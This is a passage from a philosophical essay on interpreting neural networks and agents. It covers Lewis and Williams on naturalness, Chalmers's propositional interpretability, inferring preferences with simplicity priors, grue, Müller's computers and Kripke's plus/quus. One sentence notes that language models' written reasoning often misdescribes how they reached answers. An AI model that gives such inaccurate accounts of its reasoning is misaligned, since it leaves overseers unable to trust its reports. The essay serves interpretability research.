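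Lewis replies that the constraint itself, rather than the sentence describing it, limits which interpretations are correct, just as gravity held the planets in their orbits before anyone had a theory of it. A correct interpretation has to assign natural properties to words, and making the sentence "words refer to natural properties" true is not enough.

Lewis concedes that a determined sceptic can keep asking what the words in this reply refer to, and that the rules of debate favour the sceptic. But he adds that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". The reply shows that a constraint could fix what words mean without anyone stating it, but not that naturalness is that constraint.

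Lewis is confident that some constraint exists because our words obviously refer to things. This argument is weaker for a unit in the middle of a network, since it is not obvious that the unit means anything in particular.

### Williams's account

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams tries to derive naturalness from rationality. Pautz (2021) explains this three-stage theory with the example of Sally, a prehistoric human without language, who sees a tomato and picks it.

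1. Sally's perceptions and decisions get their content from biological functions. A visual state represents something red and round if its function is to be caused by red, round things.
2. Her beliefs and desires have the content given by the interpretation that makes her most rational overall, in light of those perceptions and decisions.
3. When her group invents a language, its sentences get their meanings from the speakers' beliefs, through conventions.

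Rationality here requires more than coherence. If Sally believed that a lump of mud was in front of her and wanted to eat mud, picking the tomato would be coherent. But that belief would be an unreasonable response to seeing something red and round, so we reject this interpretation.

The same standard favours natural properties. People form many beliefs by looking for the best explanation of what they observe, and gerrymandered properties make bad explanations. An interpretation that gives Sally's concepts permuted meanings therefore makes her out to be a worse reasoner. This improves on Lewis's version because the preference for natural properties no longer needs a separate justification, at least for concepts that people use to explain things.

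Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers objections from three philosophers. One of them, Imogen Dickie, imagines that Sally watches some balls and concludes that the red ones always turn upwards, but a demon is actually hitting them at whim. Colour explains nothing in this world, so redness seems to have no advantage over a gerrymandered substitute, yet Dickie thinks that Sally can still have thoughts about the ball she is watching. Williams replies that Sally's explanation is false but still good, because it is simple, fits her data and uses a property of the right kind. To defend this, he has to say that the demon's world is abnormal even for those who live in it. He leaves open Dickie's more general worry that something could stop people from responding to reasons without changing what their thoughts are about.

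One of Pautz's objections bears directly on neural networks. Williams had required a distinct inner state for each of an agent's core beliefs. Pautz imagines an early human's twin who has the same experiences and would act in the same ways, but whose behaviour comes from a network that doesn't divide into such states. When the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, the twin surely believes that something red and round is there. Williams accepts the objection and now lets the form of an interpretation depend on how the agent works inside, so a creature that thinks with maps gets a map-like interpretation.

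But Williams rejects Pautz's further claim that hidden inner workings never affect what someone believes. He thinks a creature that chose its behaviour from a giant look-up table would be "as dumb as a toaster", however rich its experiences. Pautz also asks how the theory covers concepts that don't serve to explain anything, such as "game" and "plus". The theory would have to distinguish "plus" from a function that differs from it only for enormous numbers. Williams suggests building arithmetic from logic, but has no comparable account of "game".

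David Chalmers suggests relying more on perception. If parts of Sally's visual states represent spatial relations, her spatial concepts could inherit their meanings from those parts, which would exclude the bubble without appealing to what is reasonable to believe. Williams answers with another permutation. Whenever one thing is to the left of another, the objects the permutation pairs them with stand in the permuted version of that relation. A state with the function of responding to the first fact therefore also has the function of responding to the second, unless functions can distinguish between facts that necessarily occur together.

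Rivals to Williams's theory judge interpretations by knowledge instead. Timothy Williamson proposes that the correct interpretation is the one on which the agent knows the most. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, prefers the one on which the agent has the best dispositions to gain knowledge. These standards can select different interpretations of the same agent, so a theorist has to justify choosing one.

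Williams uses units of length to illustrate the danger of an arbitrary choice. One community might say that a table's length is 2, and a neighbouring community that it is 6.6, without either mentioning a unit. Both practices work, but each number depends on the choice of unit as well as on the table. A theory of meaning that relies on naturalness could be arbitrary in the same way. Williams thinks rationality is easier to defend, because one purpose of attributing beliefs is to find out whom we can influence by giving reasons.

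### Whether the score is evidence

Lewis's method resembles the simplicity prior for alignment maps, but the penalty is the total length, in bits, of the definitions of the properties an interpretation assigns, rather than the length of a map. Each interpretation gets a score for fit minus this penalty, and the one with the highest score is then also the most probable.

Lewis would reject this reading. He denies that naturalness is a contingent fact about what people tend to think about, or an assumption that interpreters make without evidence. On his view, to have a certain content is just to be assigned it by a high-scoring interpretation. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983), he writes that the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct". A high score makes an interpretation correct, rather than being evidence that it matches a meaning that was already there.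 The two readings select the same interpretation but have little else in common.

| Situation | If the score is evidence | If the score makes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One of two interpretations leads by 1 bit | It is correct with probability 2/3 | It is correct |
| The two interpretations tie | Each has probability 1/2, and one may still be correct | The meaning is indeterminate where they differ |
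| Someone changes the formula | The probabilities change, but the meaning doesn't | The new formula defines a different notion of meaning |

On the second reading, a probability of 2/3 can still describe an interpreter's uncertainty about which interpretation scores best. The interpreter may not know all the physical facts, or may be unable to compare all the candidates. More facts or more computation could correct such a probability, unlike the 0.8 that someone assigned to the AND reading of the gate.

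The two readings also need different justifications. An evidential prior needs something like the bin of gates, while a constitutive score, which determines what a representation means, needs an argument that it captures what belief or meaning is. For that argument, Lewis appeals to common sense about people, and Williams to the purposes of interpretation. Neither appeal supports a penalty for each extra gate in an XOR circuit, since common sense has no platitudes about what a hidden unit means.

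Near-ties cause trouble for the constitutive reading because the balance between fit and naturalness is vague. Suppose one interpretation scores 90 for fit with an unnaturalness of 10, and another scores 95 with an unnaturalness of 16. If we subtract all of the unnaturalness from the fit, the first wins by 80 to 79. If we subtract only 80% of it, the second wins by 82.2 to 82. If nothing makes one of these weights correct, the meaning is indeterminate wherever the two interpretations differ. Lewis accepts this as "moderate indeterminacy" and thinks a sensible realist should not expect more. An interpreter who instead reports a probability for each interpretation suggests that one of them is correct.

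When interpretations tie exactly, Lewis mentions that we could attribute to Karl only what they agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them assigns. But he doesn't believe that two quite different interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". Finding more constraints wouldn't break the tie in the two-node network, because no constraint that respects the symmetry can favour the A circuit over the B circuit.

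Lewis came to think that an interpretation should work best for Karl's whole kind rather than for Karl alone. In his example, a certain hardware state in a mass-produced calculator means that a particular number is in register 17. A defective calculator in that state also has the number in register 17, even if the state no longer plays its normal role in that calculator. Lässig similarly identified the neurons of one network by comparing them with those of others. But if Karl belongs to several kinds and their best interpretations conflict, his attitudes are again indeterminate.

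### Interpreting AI systems

Chalmers applies Lewis's programme to AI under the name "propositional interpretability". The interpreter starts with a network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment, and has to work out the system's propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards a proposition such as "it is hot outside". Chalmers allows a sense of "propositional attitude" so broad that even a thermostat has a goal, so the project doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds. Lewis never regarded interpreting Karl as a real-life task, but researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about an AI system.

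Knowing which concepts are active in a system would not be enough to identify its attitudes. The concepts "kill" and "humans" occur in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", and a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that wants an earthquake. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", in which one system would record another's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

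No current method comes close. Probes can test for belief-like states involving propositions that researchers specify in advance, but they don't obviously extend to goals. Methods that break activations down into features mostly find concepts. Language models can write out their reasoning in full sentences, but this written reasoning is often inaccurate about how they reached an answer.

Of Lewis's two main principles, rationalisation transfers to AI better than charity. Chalmers expects AI systems to follow some version of rationalisation, since acting on one's beliefs to get what one desires is plausibly part of having beliefs and desires. But he warns that AI psychology may be quite unlike ours. That weakens charity, which attributes to an agent the beliefs and values we would have had in its place. Without charity, nothing rules out the AI counterpart of the cruel Karl, whose actions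 make as much sense as the kind Karl's.

Chalmers classes behaviour-based interpretation as a use theory, so it shares the indeterminacies he finds in such theories. One response is to add information, as Williams does by starting with perception.

This may not be enough for a pure language model, because its inputs and outputs are both text. When it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it may believe something about France, or only something about which word comes next. Chalmers calls this question tricky. He thinks language models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language, but Newman showed that many different things can share a structure.

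## Inferring goals with a preference for simplicity

Lewis ruled out the cruel Karl by appealing to charity, a principle about what people ought to want. Computer scientists who infer people's goals from their behaviour have usually hoped that weaker assumptions would be enough. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which means searching for a reward function that explains what someone does. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. An AI system that learned the right reward function could help people even in situations where nobody had shown it what to do.

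Most of these methods assume that people choose optimally apart from random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as planning to exercise tomorrow and abandoning the plan when tomorrow comes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer who assumes nothing about how rational a person is cannot rule out any reward function from that person's behaviour. They also argued that preferring simple explanations would not identify the right one.

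### One choice and three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

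Suppose someone can have tea or coffee and always chooses tea.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | tea |
| Perverse: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | tea |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | tea |

The perverse explanation negates both the planner and the reward function of the rational one. For any planner p, the negated planner −p does with a reward function R what p would do with −R, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). The two explanations therefore predict the same behaviour in every environment, and watching the person in a restaurant or a supermarket as well wouldn't help to tell them apart. But an AI system that maximised the inferred reward would serve tea under the rational explanation and coffee under the perverse one.

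Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because an indifferent planner, which ignores rewards and always outputs the observed policy, fits all of them. With no other information, an AI system can only limit its losses. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, always serving tea could lose the person 2 units of reward, because tea might be worth −1 and coffee 1. Tossing a fair coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no strategy guarantees less. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that for any policy, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

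### Looking for the shortest explanation

A prior might still favour the right pair. The obvious candidate gives each pair a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it matches human judgements about what the person wants and where they go wrong. They argue that pairs very different from the reasonable ones have programs about as short as any pair's can be.

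1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes one short instruction. Any program for a fitting pair therefore becomes a program for the policy π with a few extra bits.
2. A few more bits turn π into a degenerate pair, one that contains no real information about the person's goals. One such pair combines the planner "do π whatever the reward" with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
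3. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most a few bits longer than the shortest pair that fits.

Negating both parts of a pair also takes only a short instruction, so the reasonable pair and its negative have similar lengths too.

The argument assumes a programming language in which all these instructions are short. It also treats a few bits as negligible, but each extra bit halves the prior, so it matters whether the reasonable pair is the shortest. If it were 30 bits shorter than each degenerate pair, the prior would favour it over each of them by about a billion to one.

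Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the description of a reasonable pair is much longer, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify the exact size of this bias and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Choosing one set of judgements therefore seems to take information that the policy doesn't contain.

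One can object that a complicated pair may still be the shortest. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, so its description must include a program that generates the policy. If a person's brain combines goals with a way of pursuing them, the shortest such program may do the same, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The argument also seems to count against using simplicity in physics. Someone could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions, with laws that do nothing, yet physicists do not regard this as a reason to give up on simplicity.

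Physics may be a special case, because physicists can often ignore the difference between theories that make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a rival to general relativity that makes identical predictions, so choosing between the two has no practical importance. R and −R also predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them matters because an AI system would use it to decide what to do for the person. *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws the same distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict their behaviour and attributing preferences to satisfy them. This answers the comparison with physics, but the claim that the reasonable pair is longer remains a conjecture.

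Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty for running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses one pair in some situations and another elsewhere to split the complexity evenly.

### Alice's poker hand

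The proofs assume that the policy is the only evidence, so they don't settle what an observer could learn by looking inside a person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

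Suppose Alice follows one of two short computer programs. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Anyone who reads the code can tell whether she wants to win or lose, if variables with names like "board" and "P_win" mean what they seem to mean. The states of a brain or a trained network have no such names. Internal evidence can therefore break the tie, but only for someone who has already interpreted some of the internal states.

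In practice, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational. Lewis's principle of charity would be one such assumption. A weaker one is that people do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random. This rules out the perverse tea drinker, but not someone whose only goal is to do whatever they actually do.

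### What remains open when the planner is known

Most researchers who study reward identification keep an assumption about the planner and ask how much ambiguity is left. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised this ambiguity exactly for several kinds of data. They group reward functions that would produce the same data, since even unlimited data cannot distinguish between them. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person takes an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, so serious mistakes are rare. Such a person's policy determines their reward function up to two kinds of change.

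One of them is potential shaping, which replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here action a leads from situation s to situation s′, γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. Suppose that γ is 0.9, and that Φ is 10 in a café and 0 everywhere else. Entering the café then adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 at the moment of entering, so the two cancel. Someone who walks through a café on the way to work might therefore love entering it and hate leaving it, or not care about it at all.

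The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a bus is late half the time. A commuter might value the trip at 4 whether or not the bus is late, or at 8 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. The average is 4 in both cases, so the commuter should walk if walking is worth 5. If a new timetable makes the bus on time 90% of the time, the average stays at 4 under the first reward function but rises to 7.2 under the second, so only the second now favours taking the bus.

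Neither change matters if the goal is to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from, but in a different environment the ambiguity can be severe. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on an action's result, as they do for the bus, the learnt reward function could have any average wherever the new environment changes the probabilities of the results.

Other kinds of data leave less ambiguity. Suppose people compare short stretches of behaviour and sometimes pick the worse one, with a probability that depends on the difference in value. If they pick the better one 73% of the time, the difference is smaller than if they do so 95% of the time. People who never made mistakes would reveal only which stretch was better. Unlimited comparisons that include such mistakes determine the reward of every possible step.

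All these results require the assumed planner to be correct, but Skalse and colleagues note that real people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Under weaker assumptions, behaviour reveals less about a person's goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning but whose average performance approaches the best possible. In general, this person's behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each situation, not how they rank the others.

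The person's beliefs may also be unknown, as Karl's were. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone do not determine both rewards and beliefs. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs by treating the rewards as known, for example by assuming that a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Or they can assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, and infer the rewards.

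### Twenty bits between two languages

Even if a simplicity prior favoured the reasonable pair, someone would have to choose the programming language that defines simplicity. Write K_L(x) for the length of the shortest program in language L that outputs x. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. For any two general-purpose languages L and M, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

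K_L(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c.

The proof uses a program in L that runs programs written in M, and c is the length of that program. Swapping L and M gives a bound in the other direction. The constant is the same for every x, so it hardly affects the complexity of very long strings.

But the odds between two interpretations depend on the difference between their lengths, which can be small even if both are long. One interpretation might use a concept that is built into one language but takes 20 extra bits to define in another.

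| Language | Length of A | Length of B | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| Second | 120 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 for B |

Changing the language multiplies the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million. If A and B made different predictions, 20 observations that were each twice as probable under the one the change disfavored would cancel this out. But if A and B fit every possible observation equally well, which one is favored will always depend on the choice of language.

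The rational and perverse tea drinkers show how easily this can happen. The perverse explanation needs extra bits for its minus signs if the language has a built-in instruction for maximising, but the rational one might need them if the built-in instruction is for minimising. In the minimising language, the program that describes the perverse drinker could also describe a rational person who minimises costs. Whether the number in the program stands for a reward or a cost is then a question of labelling, like whether a high voltage means 1 or 0.

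Learning theory offers some support for preferring simple hypotheses, but not the kind needed to settle what a network's goals are. Daniel Herrmann argued that algorithms which favour the most complex hypotheses can learn as efficiently as "Occam algorithms", which favour simple ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the definition of an Occam algorithm excludes those that favour complexity. But they too regard Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, not as proof that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

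### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that ordinary induction also depends on vocabulary. He considered a predicate, "grue", that applies to things that are green and examined before a certain date, say 2100, or blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" applies to things that are blue and examined before 2100, or green and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that emeralds first examined from 2100 onward will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that they will be blue.

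Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on the language used to define them. In English, the definition of "grue" contains a date. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" contains the date, because a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is bleen and nobody examines it before then. If a definition with a date takes 20 bits more than a built-in word, the simplicity prior favours green emeralds by about a million to one in English, and grue emeralds by the same ratio in the other language.

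Goodman preferred "green" because people have used it in many past predictions, and Lewis could have preferred it because it is more natural. Both reasons involve more than the length of a definition. The emeralds are also an easier case than interpretations of behaviour, because anyone who waits until 2100 can find out which prediction is right, whereas no future choice of drink will distinguish R from −R.

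### Computers that emulate one another

Some languages may be objectively more natural than others. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to identify the natural ones by assigning probabilities to the computers that run the programs. A computer here is any computable rule that turns input strings of 0s and 1s into output strings. A universal computer can emulate any other computer, meaning that after reading a suitable opening string, it treats the rest of its input exactly as that computer would.

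Suppose we toss a coin a million times and write down the results as a string of bits. On a natural universal computer, the shortest program for this string almost certainly has about a million bits. We can also build a strange computer that outputs the string when its input is 0 and behaves like the natural computer after reading an initial 1. The strange computer is also universal, but it needs only one bit to produce the string. It can emulate the natural computer after reading one extra bit, but the natural computer needs the whole million-bit string to emulate the strange one. Müller proposed giving strange computers a low probability because they are hard to emulate.

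We can turn this into numbers by feeding random bits to a universal computer. After reading each bit, it treats the rest of its input as some computer would, and we count this as a move to that computer. These moves form a random walk. If only one of the two possible bits leads to another universal computer, the walk takes that one. Müller hoped that the walk would have a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that another step leaves unchanged. The probability of each computer would then not depend on where the walk began.

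Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. The proof constructs a sequence of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Each computer Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal computer, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the sequence is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, so the chance of never leaving it is

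1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29.

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning. Since the walk can get from any universal computer to any other, the long-run probability of being at any particular one is zero. The probabilities in a stationary distribution must add up to 1, so no stationary distribution exists.

Müller also gives a proof from symmetry, much like the one for the two-node network. If we apply the same computable renaming to every computer's output strings, such as exchanging 0s and 1s, the set of universal computers and the moves between them stay the same. This holds for any computable renaming, so a string must have the same probability as its new name. Repeated renaming can turn any string into infinitely many others, and they would all need the same probability, which would have to be zero.

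Some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, one chooses a reset string and includes only computers that turn into one particular universal computer whenever that string appears in their input. Random input keeps producing the reset string, so the walk keeps returning to that computer. But the probabilities depend on the chosen string and computer. Renaming the outputs of any set that works also gives another set that works equally well, so none is uniquely natural. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a language will face this ambiguity. If the strings name interpretations, renaming them can swap a short name with a long one, and the method gives no basis for choosing which interpretation should have the short name.

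### Priors in the brain

Neuroscientists have a related problem when the prior belongs to the brain they are studying. Many think people and animals use probability distributions to deal with uncertainty. Critics object that almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior, so no behaviour could count against the theory.

Suppose that cars on a certain road usually travel at 20 miles per hour, and one appears to a pedestrian to be doing 40. In poor light, the pedestrian might rely more on the usual speed. If a is larger when the view is worse, one rule for doing this is

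estimate = a/(1 + a) × usual speed + 1/(1 + a) × measured speed.

With a = 3, the estimate is 25. The rule doesn't mention probabilities, and the pedestrian may have found it by trial and error. But Bayes' rule gives the same estimate if speeds and measurement errors both have bell-shaped distributions, with speeds centered on 20 with variance 1 and errors with variance 3. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, call this problem model indeterminacy. A theorem Abraham Wald published in 1947 shows that the problem is very general. Under certain conditions, a decision rule is optimal for some prior unless another rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one.

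One response is to require the prior to match the real world. Lippl and colleagues reject this requirement because someone can reason correctly from false assumptions. For example, a pedestrian who has only crossed city streets may expect country traffic to be slow and step out too soon, having used probability correctly with a mistaken prior.

What the brain state represents is also in question. If a group of neurons responds when it is dark, and the pedestrian then becomes more cautious, the neurons might represent uncertainty about the car's speed or just the darkness.

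Lippl and colleagues propose an experimentally testable definition of probabilistic representation. It has two requirements, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- Source invariance: the representation encodes uncertainty in the same way whatever causes it. Neurons that represent uncertainty about speed should respond similarly in darkness, in fog and after a very brief glimpse.
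- Probabilistic transfer: the animal uses its uncertainty consistently in different tasks. Researchers work out the animal's prior and its other assumptions from one task, then use the rules of probability to predict its behaviour in another.

The transfer test works because researchers can no longer choose a new prior to fit each task. It can reveal differences between the predictions of rival explanations. It wouldn't distinguish the rational tea drinker from the perverse one, since both explanations lead to the same predictions on every task.

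The evidence from people is mixed. Lippl and colleagues cite some studies of perceptual decisions as support. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, argued that there was not enough behavioural evidence that the brain represents probabilities at every stage of perception. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* adds that full Bayesian inference would take more time and energy than a brain has.

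Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can record every unit. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025) describes small networks that learned either to estimate a quantity from two noisy signals or to add two such quantities. A separate decoder network could recover the correct posterior distribution from the 200 hidden units, but this doesn't show that the networks represented probabilities. The hidden units kept most of the information in the input, including details that the task didn't require, much like a control network that copied its input. The posterior can be calculated from the input alone, so a flexible decoder may have done the calculation itself. The networks also performed unreliably when the signals were stronger than any in training.

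## Kripke's adder: when an interpretation itself needs interpreting

When a decoder recovers a probability from a network's hidden units, someone still has to interpret the decoder's output as a probability. Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* uses an example from basic arithmetic to show how widely this problem can apply.

### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because until now she has used "plus" to mean a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

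x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and disputes only which of two functions Jones's word stood for. All her past answers fit both functions, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her new answer, "125", doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows only what she says now, and the sceptic will reply that she has misapplied her own word. Examining emeralds after 2100, by contrast, would show whether they are green or grue.

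A simplicity prior would favour plus, because quus has the longer definition in our vocabulary. Kripke considered simplicity and rejected it as an answer to the sceptic. In the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows Jones a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. Assigning a high probability to "Jones meant plus" doesn't identify such a fact.

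Lewis thought that naturalness could settle whether Jones means plus or quus. He held that if she adds large numbers, she is going on as before, that quadding them would be doing something different, and that nothing in her amounts to an intention to switch. On this view, simplicity is part of what makes her mean plus, rather than evidence that she does. Boghossian objects that he can see no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that Jones knows what she means without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. This matters less for a network, since we can ask what its states mean without assuming that the network knows.

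### Rules for applying rules

Jones might answer that she learned a procedure. To add x and y, she counts out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount". Quounting a heap gives the usual number unless someone made the heap by joining two others, at least one with 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. If Jones explains "count" by a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

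Kripke took the problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In one example, a builder has a table with written signs in one column and pictures of building stones in the other. The builder has learned to look straight across from a sign to its picture, but someone could read the table along other lines and fetch different stones. Arrows printed on the table could show which way to read it, but the arrows could also be read in different ways. Wittgenstein writes that any interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

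### The regress with models

According to Boghossian, the sceptic's argument depends only on what it is to have content, so it applies to anything said to have content. Applied to networks, the argument starts with a device or network N whose states fit several readings, such as the AND/OR gate.

1. The measurements on N fit AND and OR equally well, so someone trains a network, M, to give each reading a probability.
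2. M has two output units, and for this gate their activations are 0.8 and 0.2. They favour AND if the first unit stands for AND and a larger activation stands for a higher probability. They favour OR if the first unit stands for OR, or if each activation stands for the probability that a reading is wrong.
3. All these ways of reading M fit every weight and activation inside it.
4. If someone trains another network to give probabilities to the readings of M, its outputs need reading too, and the problem in step 2 returns.

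However many models we add, the last one still needs an interpretation from outside the series. In practice, this comes from M's developers, who labelled the training examples and penalised M's errors on the assumption that its first output was the probability of AND. M's outputs are about AND because its developers had thoughts about AND. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, calls this kind of aboutness derived, because it depends on other states that are already about something. Original aboutness, if it exists, has no such dependence. M's outputs can convey its developers' opinions about N, but the regress then continues with the developers, unless their own thoughts have original aboutness.

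An older objection is to theories that say people understand words by consulting something in their heads. Suppose someone picks out red things by comparing them with a mental image of red. Wittgenstein asks how they know which colour the image shows. If an inner voice gives the instruction instead, they have to know how to obey it. If a little person in the head, or homunculus, reads the image, that person needs the understanding that the theory was supposed to explain.

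A homunculus becomes harmless if we give it a simpler job than the whole person has, then divide that job into still simpler ones until a mechanism can do them. Similarly, M's outputs could feed a circuit that lights a lamp marked "AND" whenever the first output is larger than the second. This explains how the lamp lights up, but without the mark, it would be as hard to say what the lamp means as what M's output means.

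Wentworth makes a similar point about labels in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. A well-known kind of probability model consists of named variables joined by arrows. In one example, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations never use the names, although the names make the model look easy to understand. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Checking that a variable labelled "tree" really tracks trees is as hard as checking what a neuron tracks. A commenter objects that a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is still easier to understand than one with 5,000. The smaller model's workings are easier to understand, but if we replaced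 M with a small probability model, we would still not know what its outputs are about.

### What a good track record settles

Kripke's sceptic asks what makes one meaning correct. An engineer with a box of logic gates usually asks how to find out which reading is correct. Either question can start a regress, but a reliable M can stop only the regress that starts from the engineer's question.

M is calibrated if 80% of the readings to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose that blueprints survive for 1,000 gates and that M's first output is 0.8 for 500 of them. If 400 of those 500 are AND gates, an output of 0.8 is good evidence for AND, whatever goes on inside M. If only 100 are AND gates, the engineer learns to read the output as the probability that the gate is not AND. Either way, the engineer can check M against known gates, as we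 check a thermometer against ice and boiling water, and doesn't need another network to interpret it. M may still fail on gates unlike those with blueprints, just as any instrument may fail in conditions where it hasn't been checked.

Calibration is agreement with the correct readings, so it requires that correct readings exist. The correct readings for the gates come from the blueprints, but a unit in the middle of a trained network has no blueprint. Researchers could calibrate M against expert opinion instead, and its 0.8 would then be a good estimate of the share of experts who would choose a reading. That would not explain what makes the experts right, if they are, so the sceptic's question needs a different kind of answer.

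### Dispositions

Perhaps Jones means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum, as a fragile glass is disposed to break when struck. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything she is disposed to do. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody could get it there. Boghossian answers that it would be the same glass there, whereas Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe, and what she could do with such a brain doesn't show what she is disposed to do now.

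This objection is weaker for networks. A network's weights determine its output for every input it can accept, and researchers can test it on 68 + 57 or any other such sum. Some designs apply the same weights to inputs of any length, so their output is mathematically determined even for an enormous number, and we don't have to imagine a different network. But this is true only of the network as a mathematical object. An actual chip can overheat and give another answer, just as the parts of Wittgenstein's machine can bend or melt. To call that a malfunction, we must already have decided which behaviour counts as the network's own.

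Kripke's objection from error is harder to answer. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and has made a mistake, but if dispositions fix meaning, Smith means addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer.

Networks provide real examples. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, trained small language models to add numbers of up to a certain length, then tested them on longer numbers.

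| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
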